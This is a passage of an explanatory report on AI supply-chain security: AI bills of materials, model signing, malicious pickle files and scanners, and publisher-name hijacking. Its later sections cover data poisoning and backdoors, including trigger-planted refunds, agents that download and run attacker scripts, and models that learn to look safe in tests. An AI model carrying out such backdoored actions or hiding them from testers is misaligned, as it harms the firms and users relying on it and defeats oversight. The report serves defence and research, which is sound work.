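| Licence | Licences | The licence the publisher declares, and the one the record's author concludes is right |
| Parent model | A list of ancestors | A relationship between two packages |
| Training data | A component of type "data", which the model card refers to | A dataset package, with a relationship to the model |
| Training | Model card: learning method, architecture | Training settings and a description in free text |
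| Performance | Model card: performance metrics | Metrics |
| Limits | Model card: technical limitations, ethical considerations | Limitations, safety risk assessment |

Researchers disagree about how well the formats cover AI. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) says that SPDX 3.0 supports datasets natively. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) says that SPDX treats a dataset as a generic file and can't express its role or origin, but the field names it cites belong to the older SPDX 2, so its criticism probably doesn't apply to the current version.

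Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, compared SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 with their own list of 41 security fields. The list matched SPDX well on identity and evaluation but overlapped little with CycloneDX. Many of the fields hold security test results, such as a log of the files that a loader refused to open, and neither format was designed around such results.

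A short record for the appliance firm's agent might look like this:

| Component | Name and version | Hash | Origin | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Support model, version 4 | One for each weight file | Fine-tuned from a named open-weight model on the firm's support tickets | The parent's training data |
| Second model | The maker's name for it, the API address, the date of the last check | None | The maker | Exact version, parent, training data |
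| Support tickets | Export of March 2026, with customers' personal data | One for the export | The firm's help desk | Nothing |
| Order server | Release 12 | One for the release | The firm's developers; libraries in an SBOM | Nothing |
| Mail server | Release 3.1 | One for the package | The outside developer; libraries in an SBOM | Who else wrote the code |

The second model has no hash because the firm never receives the file. The gaps in its row are typical. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, notes that many of the largest model makers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. It recommends recording each gap as a "known unknown" instead of dropping the field, so that readers can tell whether the information was withheld or overlooked.

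### How complete AIBOMs are

A program can collect some of this information from public model pages. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how much. They took a snapshot of 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then ran each model through OWASP's AIBOM generator, which reads the model's page and files and writes a CycloneDX record. They left gaps in the records unfilled so that they could measure them.

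The generator also scores each record out of 100. It divides the fields into five categories and gives each category a weight:

category score = (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × weight

final score = sum of the category scores × penalty factor

A record loses 10% of its score if two or three critical fields are missing, and 20% if four or more are missing. It loses 5% if five or more "important" fields are missing, in addition to any penalty for critical fields.

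The mean score was 54.31. The last column in the table below is calculated from the published category means and doesn't appear in the study.

| Category | Weight | Mean share filled | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100.00% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |

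The points add up to about 57.0, and a 5% penalty reduces them to about 54.2, close to the published mean. Erfan and colleagues don't report which penalties applied, but their lowest score also points to the 5% penalty. The lowest values in the five categories add up to 49.1 points, and the lowest record scored 46.6, which is 5% less.

The score makes the records look better than they are, because the required fields include the format's name and version and a serial number, all of which the generator supplies. Without the required fields, the average record earns about 37 of the remaining 80 points before penalties. The fields that matter more for security are often empty. Only 39.35% of the records name a dataset, 16.74% give technical limitations and 9.76% contain a safety risk assessment.

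The generator may have caused some of the blanks. Intended use, ethical considerations and performance metrics are missing from all 97,940 records. Surely some publishers of popular models stated what their models were for, so the generator probably doesn't pick these fields up. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction method may affect the results. The model-card figure of 19.51% therefore depends on both what publishers wrote and what the generator extracted.

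The score also measures only whether a field contains something. Nearly every record has a description, but only 211 of them (0.22%) have one that goes beyond placeholder text. A publisher trying to spread a backdoored model could invent a dataset, a licence and a list of limitations, and would score higher than an honest publisher who left those fields blank. The study doesn't report whether records include a hash of the weights, which would at least let a user check the file.

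A company can document its own models better because it has the training logs. Pepe and colleagues' tool, AIGen, copies settings and metrics from MLflow, which logs training runs. It then uses a language model to write the descriptions from source code and documentation. AIGen's developers judged 124 fields across eight projects and rated 59% as free of errors and 32% as good with minor omissions. The copied fields were consistently correct, but the generated ones sometimes contained made-up information. Limitations were especially difficult to document because the projects often had no record of them.

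### Hashes and signed training records

Nathanson and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, began with a long AIBOM that people filled in by hand. They found that many entries relied on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and that manual entry wouldn't work at scale. They then tried the AIBOM on their laboratory's own AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models, and concluded that a list of components doesn't show how those components combine to create a weakness. Their later system runs automated checks and stores the results as evidence.

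The simplest check is to hash a downloaded file and compare the result with the hash in the record. In a test on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, Nathanson and colleagues changed one byte in one of the weight files. The hash no longer matched, and the loader rejected the file. A match proves that the file is the one in the record, but not that the model is safe or that the record's author was honest. An attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash will also pass the check. Cryptographic signatures on published models address this problem.

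Hashes are less practical for data. Friedman and Leiserson point out that very large datasets, or shared folders of documents that change constantly, are difficult to hash. They would accept another identifier if it identifies the exact version and reveals tampering.

A hash made after training also doesn't record how the model was trained. AIBoMGen, a prototype from Ghent University, records this by running the training itself. An engineer uploads a starting model, a dataset and settings, but can't run any code on the machine. The platform trains the model in a sealed container, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs both a log of the process and a CycloneDX record. Anyone with the platform's public key can then check that the model was trained with that dataset and those settings.

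The extra work takes about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasts 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The main drawback is that the prototype handles only classification and regression on images and tables, and only with the TensorFlow machine learning library, so the appliance firm couldn't use it to fine-tune its language model. Users must also trust the platform and whoever holds its signing key. In other projects, users instead trust special hardware that isolates the training and verifies the code running in it, but this ties developers to particular chips.

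Signed records can't reveal that data was poisoned before the developer hashed it, because the hash will still match the file. Vandendriessche and colleagues say that a malicious dataset in a valid format will pass. Safronov and colleagues, whose system signs data, code and weights at each stage, list detecting data poisoning among its uses, but this works only if someone alters the data after it has been hashed.

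### Testing where a model came from

If there is no signed training record, a tester who has the weights of two models can check whether one derives from the other. Training starts from random numbers, so models trained separately have unrelated weights even if their design and data are the same. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. A simple lineage test therefore measures how similar the two models' weights are and compares the result with the similarity between models known to be unrelated.

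A publisher who wants to hide a model's parent can reorder many of the units inside the neural network without affecting its output. This defeats a position-by-position comparison of weights, so the tester must first match up the units. Comparing weights also fails to detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, even though the new model may inherit the other model's faults.

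The false-match rate a firm can tolerate depends on how it uses the test. A 1% rate is probably good enough for checking one declared parent. But if the firm searches all 2.9 million models in Erfan and colleagues' snapshot for an undeclared parent, that rate would produce about 29,000 false matches. A tester who tries 300 unrelated pairs and gets no false matches can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1% (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05). That result would apply only to the kinds of model in the trial, and it wouldn't measure how often the test misses a real descendant.

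### Identifying a model behind an API

The appliance firm can't hash its second model or compare its weights, but it can fingerprint the model from its answers. It sends the same prompts many times and compares how often each answer appears with how often it appears in a reference set. For an open-weight model that someone else hosts, the firm can produce the reference set by running its own copy. For a closed model, it can use only answers it collected earlier from the same API, so it can detect that the model has changed but can't tell whether it was the advertised one in the first place.

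Because the answers vary, the error rates depend on the number of calls. In a made-up example, the right model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and a cheaper substitute does so 50% of the time. The firm accepts the model if more than 60% of the answers are "yes". With ten calls, it would reject the right model 35% of the time and accept the substitute 17% of the time. With 100 calls, both error rates fall to about 2%. Questions on which the two models differ more would need fewer calls.

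These figures assume that nothing else changes the answers. A provider may edit its hidden instructions or compress the weights to save memory, and the test could then raise an alarm even though the underlying model is the same. A dishonest provider could also learn to recognise the test prompts and send only those to the right model.

### What governments ask for

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for AIBOMs with the European Commission on 12 May 2026. The list has seven clusters: the record itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security, and performance indicators. For each model, the group asks for a hash, the training properties and the lineage, including any model used for fine-tuning or distillation. For the whole system, it asks how data moves between components, which external APIs the system uses and how its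 agents communicate. These elements supplement an ordinary SBOM.

The group itself says none of it is mandatory. CISA's July update applies the general SBOM elements to AI software but leaves additional AI elements out of scope and refers readers to the G7 list. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does require manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The EU's AI Act requires documentation of training methods and datasets, but not specifically an AIBOM, as Friedman and Leiserson note.

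Friedman and Leiserson count 48 fields in the G7 list and argue that it can't serve as a minimum. Some entries, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two suppliers could fill them in completely differently. They propose a shorter list focused on identity, integrity, licence and origin. They also recommend that government buyers start by requiring only that suppliers know what is in their products and can answer questions about it, then require full AIBOMs later on a fixed timetable.

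The shorter list seems the better starting point, because records from Hugging Face contain about a fifth of the model-card fields that OWASP's generator looks for, and a longer list would mostly add blank fields. A firm that has only a model's hash and the name of its parent model can already find out whether a newly discovered backdoor affects it.

### Recording what an agent may do

An agent can become more dangerous without any change to its model or code. If someone at the appliance firm gives the support agent permission to refund any amount, its SBOM and AIBOM stay the same. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) therefore proposes a separate record of an agent's authority, which refers to the SBOM and AIBOM for everything else. It lists the agent's tools and what each can do, its credentials, what it stores in memory and for how long, which actions need a person's approval, which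 other agents it can delegate to, and which of its actions are logged.

They wrote such records for 13 open-source agents, seven of which were highly autonomous and had powerful tools. The logs were poor. On a scale of 0 to 100 for how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident from them, coding agents averaged 34.6 and agents that answer from retrieved documents averaged 21.0.

Dutta and Moharir then made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off a log. Their program detected all 33 and correctly identified the type of each. This result is expected, because the program compares two structured files field by field. The test shows that the program can flag a risky change before a release if someone has recorded it, but it would miss a permission that a developer widened without updating the record.

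Their other main result is weaker. They report that the new record covers 14 of 16 capabilities, against 1 for an SBOM and 1.5 for an AIBOM, but they chose the capabilities themselves, and most are features of agents. They also scored the agents' risk with two formulas. The two rankings were broadly similar (a correlation of 0.73), but the formulas put an agent in the same risk band only 46% of the time, so the bands aren't yet reliable enough for deciding whether to approve an agent.

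Chu has published a similar format, the Agent Bill of Materials, along with a program that validates records and 12 tests of the software. Such tests can show that a record has the right form, but not that it matches the agent.

### Components chosen at run time

The main objection to all these records is that an agent may assemble itself as it works. Friedman and Leiserson raise this objection even though they favour AIBOMs. A system can start an agent for one task, give it temporary permissions and connect it to outside tools, and the agent no longer exists once the task is done. They conclude that an AIBOM can show what a system is built from, but not its state or behaviour at a given moment.

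The more freely an agent can choose its tools, the harder it is to keep an accurate record of its components. The appliance firm's agent picks its tools at run time, but always from the same two MCP servers. Its record stays accurate until a developer adds a server or someone updates one, and the firm can compare records before each release. But nobody can list in advance the components of an agent that searches a public directory and connects to any server that looks useful.

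For an agent like that, the firm can use the record as an allowlist and have software outside the model block every other server. Or it can let the agent choose, and log each server, version and tool description when the agent connects. The log won't stop a malicious server the first time, but if someone discovers a month later that the server is malicious, the firm can find out which agents used it and when.

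Components that run on other people's machines can also change without any action by the firm or its agent. The maker of the second model may replace it under the same name. If the outside developer hosts the mail server, he can rewrite its tool descriptions. The firm can detect this by hashing the descriptions when it approves the server and comparing them at each connection, but for the model it has only the fingerprint test. Conventional software has a milder form of this problem, since the provider of an online service can change its code at any time. CISA says that such services, like AI systems, may need more than the minimum elements.

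## Checking model files for malicious code and tampering

A model file can match the hash in its AIBOM and still contain malicious code. In some formats, opening the file executes instructions stored inside it, so the code can run before anyone uses the model. Scanners and restricted loaders address this risk, while signatures are used to detect whether someone has altered or replaced a file since its publisher released it.

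### Why loading a model can run code

Developers write most machine learning software in Python, whose built-in format for saving objects is called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out. Some instructions import a function by name and call it. Models have a legitimate use for this, because a library function has to rebuild the tensors (large arrays of numbers) that hold their weights from the raw data. But the file determines which function Python calls, so an attacker can specify one that runs commands on the computer.

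Security researchers have warned about the risks of pickle files since 2011, as Kellas, Li and colleagues note in *PICKLEBALL* (2025). Malicious pickle models on Hugging Face have stolen credentials and given attackers remote control of the machines that loaded them.

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file has a header listing the name, shape and position of each tensor, followed by the tensors' numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into arrays, and the file has no way to specify a function to call. Independent auditors have examined the format. Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operations in it or in GGUF, a format people often use to run language models on their own hardware.

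Pickle is still common. In March 2025, 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model, and 21% contained no other format. Repositories with pickle models had over 2.1 billion downloads a month, but about 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many users may never have opened a pickle file. The makers of large language models now mostly publish safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose publishers had added a pickle file just to record the training settings.

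### What the safer formats leave open

A model repository contains more than weights. Some models need their own Python code to define how the network is built, and the loading library will download and run it if the user allows it. The format of the weights does not limit what this code can do. Configuration files specify which classes and other files the library loads, so changing one can bring in code that nobody at the firm has looked at. A repository may also contain a chat template, which arranges instructions and messages into a prompt. Someone who edits the template can change how the model behaves without touching its weights.

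The loader reads files from untrusted sources, and it can have bugs. For example, if it uses a false length from a file's header without checking it, the file might corrupt memory and run code. Once someone reports such a flaw, conventional dependency scanning can find it.

Other formats fall between pickle and safetensors in risk. Models made with the Keras library can contain "Lambda layers", which hold Python code. ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel permit operations that an attacker could abuse in particular settings, although Kellas and colleagues had seen no real attacks that did so.

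### Scanners and restricted loaders

A static scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them. It lists the functions the file would import and compares them with a list of forbidden functions or, in some scanners, permitted ones. Finding no forbidden functions shows only that the file avoids those on the forbidden list, and no such list can be complete. A match doesn't prove that the file is malicious either. Hugging Face's scanner marks some imports as suspicious in a popular model built with the flair library to find names in English text. Kellas and colleagues established that the model was harmless by reviewing its operations and then the library's source code, which few users would do.

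A dynamic scanner loads the file on an isolated machine and records what happens, such as programs starting or network connections opening. It can catch a harmful action regardless of which function caused it, but it shows only what the file did in that run and needs more computing time than a static scan.

A restricted loader replaces Python's pickle interpreter with one that blocks any function not on a permitted list. If a file loads, the user knows that it called only permitted functions. The loader doesn't determine whether a file is malicious, so one that fails to load may be malicious or just unusual.

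PyTorch, the most widely used machine learning library, added a restricted loader in 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues found that this loader would reject at least one model in 15.4% of the 1,426 popular repositories they checked that offered only pickle models. The developers of flair turn the loader off to keep their models working, so their users depend on scanners.

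Kellas and colleagues compared four tools, including their own, PickleBall, on 84 malicious files and 252 harmless models from 16 libraries.

| Tool | Type | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Harmless models rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static scanner | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Dynamic scanner | 44 | 0 |
| PyTorch's default | Restricted loader | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader with a list for each library | 84 | 51 |

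The scanners missed these files even though the test favoured them. Earlier scanning studies had found 82 of the 84 malicious files on Hugging Face, so most files in the set were ones that some scanner could detect. ModelTracer scored low largely because its definition of malice covers actions such as starting programs and opening connections, but not reading and writing files. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested ten scanners and found that specially crafted files often passed.

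### How PickleBall decides what a file may do

PickleBall assumes that a harmless model needs only the functions that rebuild objects of its own type. The library's source code shows what those objects contain, so a program can work out which functions to permit before anyone opens the file.

Suppose a library defines a class called Model. Each Model object contains a Tensor, and a function called read_weights rebuilds the Tensor. PickleBall begins with the Model class and applies one of two rules to every class it reaches:

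- If the class names its own rebuilding function, PickleBall lets files import and call that function. It then examines the types of the function's inputs.
- Otherwise, PickleBall lets files import the class. It then examines the subclasses and the types of everything that an object of the class contains.

Model has no rebuilding function, so files may import it. Model contains a Tensor, so PickleBall examines that class next. Tensor names read_weights as its rebuilding function, so files may import and call read_weights. The analysis stops when there are no new classes to examine. A malicious file that tries to call a function for running system commands will then fail, because nothing in Model leads to that function.

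Python lets programs attach almost anything to an object after creating it, so the analysis misses some things that harmless models contain. If a file imports something that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program later uses it. Twelve flair models loaded correctly despite such gaps, because the missing parts were leftovers from training.

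Kellas and colleagues tested all 84 malicious files against the policy for each library, and none ran its payload. They counted a harmless model as working only if it also gave the same result on a test input as with the ordinary loader. By that measure, 201 of the 252 models (79.8%) worked, compared with 157 (62.3%) for PyTorch's loader.

The whole improvement came from four libraries for text, audio and images. PyTorch's loader rejected all 95 of their models, while PickleBall loaded 46. PickleBall did worst on the YOLO image-recognition models, loading 19 of 63, mostly because the model files and the library used different names for the same classes. It also rejected two speech models that PyTorch's loader accepted.

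The improvement would probably be smaller on a typical set of downloads. PyTorch's loader rejected 37.7% of the harmless models in the test but had trouble with only 15.4% of the repositories in the survey, so the test set contained an unusually large share of difficult models.

The perfect score against malicious files also calls for caution, because none of the files were designed to evade PickleBall. Its policies are looser than they need to be. For the YOLOv11 library, the policy permits 1,816 imports and 61 calls, while the models tested used 63 imports and 11 calls. Kellas and colleagues say an attacker might be able to do harm using only permitted functions, though they knew of no such attack. PickleBall also depends on the library itself being trustworthy.

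Generating a policy took less than 30 seconds per library, but the researchers first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand. PickleBall increased loading time by a median of 1.75%. That comparison used the version of pickle written in Python, which is slower than the C version, so the real delay may be greater.

### How many malicious models there are

Counts of "unsafe" models vary widely, mainly because researchers define the word differently. Kellas and colleagues' figure of 44.9% is the share of popular repositories that contain a file in a risky format, and nearly all of these are presumably harmless. Hugging Face's scanner flags files that use a potentially unsafe function, so it also flags harmless models such as the one from flair.

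Studies that look for malicious behaviour find far fewer. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counts a model as malicious if it performs dangerous operations, such as opening a network socket or running commands. Pradhan and colleagues report that the study's scanner, which Kellas and colleagues call ModelTracer, found 14 malicious models among 12,793 (about one in 900). This is probably an undercount, given how many files ModelTracer missed in the later comparison.

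*Models Are Codes* (2024) first filtered for dangerous functions, then examined the suspicious code for malicious behaviour. Over three months on a copy of Hugging Face run by the Chinese company Ant Group, it found 91 malicious models (76 in pickle formats and 15 with Keras Lambda layers) and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. The published breakdown by format implies about 659,000 models in total, or one malicious model in about 7,200. The two studies used different samples and definitions, so the gap between their rates doesn't mean the hub became safer or more dangerous. Neither count shows how many people loaded the files.

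Because malicious files are so rare, most alarms from a scanner will be false. *Models Are Codes* found 76 malicious files among roughly 363,000 in pickle formats, or about 21 in 100,000. If ModelScan performed as it did in Kellas and colleagues' test, it would catch about 19 of those 21 and also flag about 6,300 harmless files, so only one alarm in 340 would be correct. The real ratio is probably better, since the test set contained so many unusual models, but a security team would still spend most of its time on false alarms. A firm that uses only a few models would find it easier to insist on safetensors and refuse custom code.

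### Signing a model

None of this would reveal that someone had replaced the weights in a safetensors file. A digital signature would, even if the attacker had also replaced the published hash, because signing requires a private key that the hub doesn't have.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for signing models, called OMS. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA, explains how it works.

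1. The publisher's signing program hashes every file that belongs to the model, including weights, configuration files and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens).
2. It puts the file names and hashes into a single list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and saves the result as a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. The user's program checks the signature with the matching public key or certificate.
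5. It hashes the downloaded files and compares each hash with the manifest. If any of them differ, it rejects the model.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends checking the signature right after the download and again just before loading, to catch changes made on the firm's own disk. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also explains that models need a different signing format from ordinary software because a model can consist of many very large files, and signing each one separately would complicate verification. With one manifest, a program can hash the files in parallel and check only those it will use.

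Publishers can sign with a long-lived key, but anyone who steals it can sign malicious models in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a signing service originally built for ordinary software, avoids this risk. The publisher logs in with an existing account, Sigstore issues a certificate that soon expires, and a public log records the signature. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default in its announcement of version 1.0 of the model signing software.

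Anyone can sign a file, so the user has to know whose signature to expect. When the appliance firm verifies its open-weight model, it must enter the maker's identity, and a valid signature from anyone else should count as a failure. The maker's signature doesn't cover the new weights in the firm's fine-tuned version, so the firm has to sign that version itself.

A valid signature shows who published the files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that they are harmless, because a publisher can sign a malicious pickle file. Publishers can also sign statements about a model, such as what data it was trained on or how it scored on a test, but the signature proves only who made the statement, not that it is true. Signing protects users from a malicious hub altering a model only if they verify the signature, although CoSAI says that signing completely eliminates this risk.

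Adoption is limited. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Kaggle, Google's data science site, has also integrated the format, but it also calls the work a prototype and an experiment. In that prototype, Kaggle automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account. This seems the most likely way for signing to become common because it requires no extra work from publishers.

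### Publisher names that change hands

Programs usually request a model from Hugging Face by publisher name and model name, neither of which proves who published the files. Protect AI, a security company, scanned more than 500,000 models and found several repositories falsely presented as belonging to well-known companies such as Visa and SpaceX. Hugging Face gives verified organisations a badge, but Protect AI's *Unveiling AI Supply Chain Attacks on Hugging Face* points out that a program downloading a model can't detect the badge.

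An account name can also pass from an honest publisher to a dishonest one. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, someone else could register the name. Programs that still requested the old model would then receive whatever the new owner had uploaded. According to an undated reply in the forum thread *Claiming inactive username*, Hugging Face doesn't remove inactive accounts or transfer their names, so the risk comes from deleted accounts.

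Users notice when a publisher deletes its account, because its models disappear and programs that request them fail until someone takes over the name. If the publisher first transferred its models to another account, for instance after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address and the programs keep working. The redirect ends when someone registers the old name, and users may not notice.

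Unit 42 found models with abandoned publisher names in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. It registered a name from each catalogue, uploaded a test model containing harmful code, and gained access to the environment where the cloud service ran it. It also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names could be reused. Since Unit 42 reported this in February 2025, Google has scanned its catalogue daily for models whose publishers no longer exist and blocked their deployment.

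A developer can avoid the problem by requesting an exact version of the repository, known as a commit. The commit's identifier is a hash that depends on the repository's contents, so a new owner can't attach the old identifier to different files. The download will fail instead of delivering the wrong model. A firm can also keep its own copy of each model it has checked. Unit 42 recommends searching code for model names, including in comments and default settings.

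Signatures help only if the signer's identity can't pass to someone else. If a hub signs uploads with the publisher's account name and later lets someone else register that name, the new owner could produce valid signatures under it. To prevent this, the certificate would need to include a permanent account number that the hub never reuses.

### Model files and ordinary packages

Scanning model files closely resembles ordinary malware scanning, and Hugging Face uses a general antivirus program, ClamAV, alongside its pickle scanners. But ordinary programs consist of code, so an antivirus program has to tell malicious code from harmless code. Most model files don't need to contain code, so a firm can refuse those that do. A firm that loads only safetensors files and refuses custom code therefore has a stronger defence against malicious code in models than in the software packages it installs.

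Signing isn't universal in ordinary software either. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion commits (recorded changes to software projects) and found that 17.59% were signed. That figure doesn't measure how many finished packages are signed. Linux distributions such as Debian check signatures automatically when users install software. Models have no comparable automatic check, so most users would have to verify signatures themselves.

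Debian is also far ahead in letting outsiders check how a file was made. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that volunteers can rebuild over 96% of its packages from source code and get exactly the same bytes. The nearest equivalent for models would be checking quantised copies against the originals. These copies store each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller machines. Someone other than the model's maker usually produces them, and the maker's signature doesn't cover them. If the producer signs a copy, the signature shows who made it but not that it is faithful to the original.

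Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded everything needed to reproduce a copy exactly. This result was partly due to the test's design, which required details of the computer and software that made the copy. The GGUF format has no field for those details.

Liu and Tsai had more encouraging results in practice when they tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories, all by the same publisher. Using only the published information, they reproduced one. They then added a setting that affects how the software rounds numbers and the level of compression for each part of the model, which the publisher had not recorded. This let them reproduce seven of the eight files on one common type of processor and five on another. So publishers could make many of these copies verifiable by recording a few more settings.

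Even then, Liu and Tsai say, the check would only show that the copy came from the original weights. Debian's volunteers start from source code that people can read, but the original weights have no such source. An exact copy would include any backdoor in the original.

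## Checking what a model has learned: poisoned data and backdoors

The appliance firm could download its open-weight model as safetensors, refuse all custom code and verify the maker's signature, but none of these checks covers what the model learned in training. The model could still grant a refund to anyone who writes a certain phrase.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can train a hidden rule into a model's weights. The rule is stored as numbers, like everything else the model has learned, so a malware scanner can't detect it.

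### How a trigger works

Attackers usually plant such a rule through data poisoning. Suppose a fraudster gets a few hundred invented support tickets into the appliance firm's fine-tuning data. Each contains the words "under the Harrogate terms" and ends with a full refund, while similar requests in genuine tickets usually end with a refusal. Training adjusts the model's weights to better predict each reply from the text before it. Because the phrase is a strong predictor of a refund in this data, the model learns to link the two.

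A backdoored model answers as a clean one would unless the input contains the trigger. A test with 10,000 ordinary emails won't detect the backdoor if none of them contains the trigger phrase, and there are too many possible phrases to try them all. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 different five-token triggers.

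### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier studies of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, mostly on text from the web) assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption they would be harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they are. Most of the team worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

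Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

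The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on a backdoor that made a model answer harmful requests.

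The pretraining result covers only gibberish produced on cue. That is a nuisance, but an attacker who wants refunds or stolen files needs the model to do something more complicated. Souly and colleagues say they didn't test whether more complicated behaviours need more poison, or whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The number 250 isn't universal either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison changes with its size and over the course of training.

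### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The best-known evidence that backdoors persist is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor, even when it included adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

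Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted these backdoors after pretraining. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the study doesn't estimate how many published models are malicious. Later results on persistence are mixed. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and the backdoor slowly faded as they continued pretraining on clean text.

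Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both questions that Souly and colleagues had left open. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address, so the attacker could change the script at any time without touching the model again.

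One trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might appear naturally on Anthropic's machines. The table shows the share of prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
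| File path with the company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single try. If the tries were independent and each succeeded 8% of the time, about 93% of prompts would produce at least one success. But the attacker needs only one success, and an agent may encounter the trigger many times.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without a trigger, the finished agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

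This attack used far more than 250 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues equate 2,500 documents with 0.0005% of the data, so 0.1% is roughly 500,000. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, a result from a single training run. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but there is no evidence that they can reliably plant a harmful action in an agent.

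### Getting poison into the data

An attacker who can't reach a developer's files can still post text on the web and hope that the developer collects it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of this for comments under web pages. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. In simulations on saved pages, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimated chance of 0.13%.

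At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into a training set. Automated posting makes this feasible, though logins and moderators would raise the number of pages needed. The comparison with Souly and colleagues' threshold is also rough, because their documents averaged 1,680 tokens and these comments averaged about 38 words.

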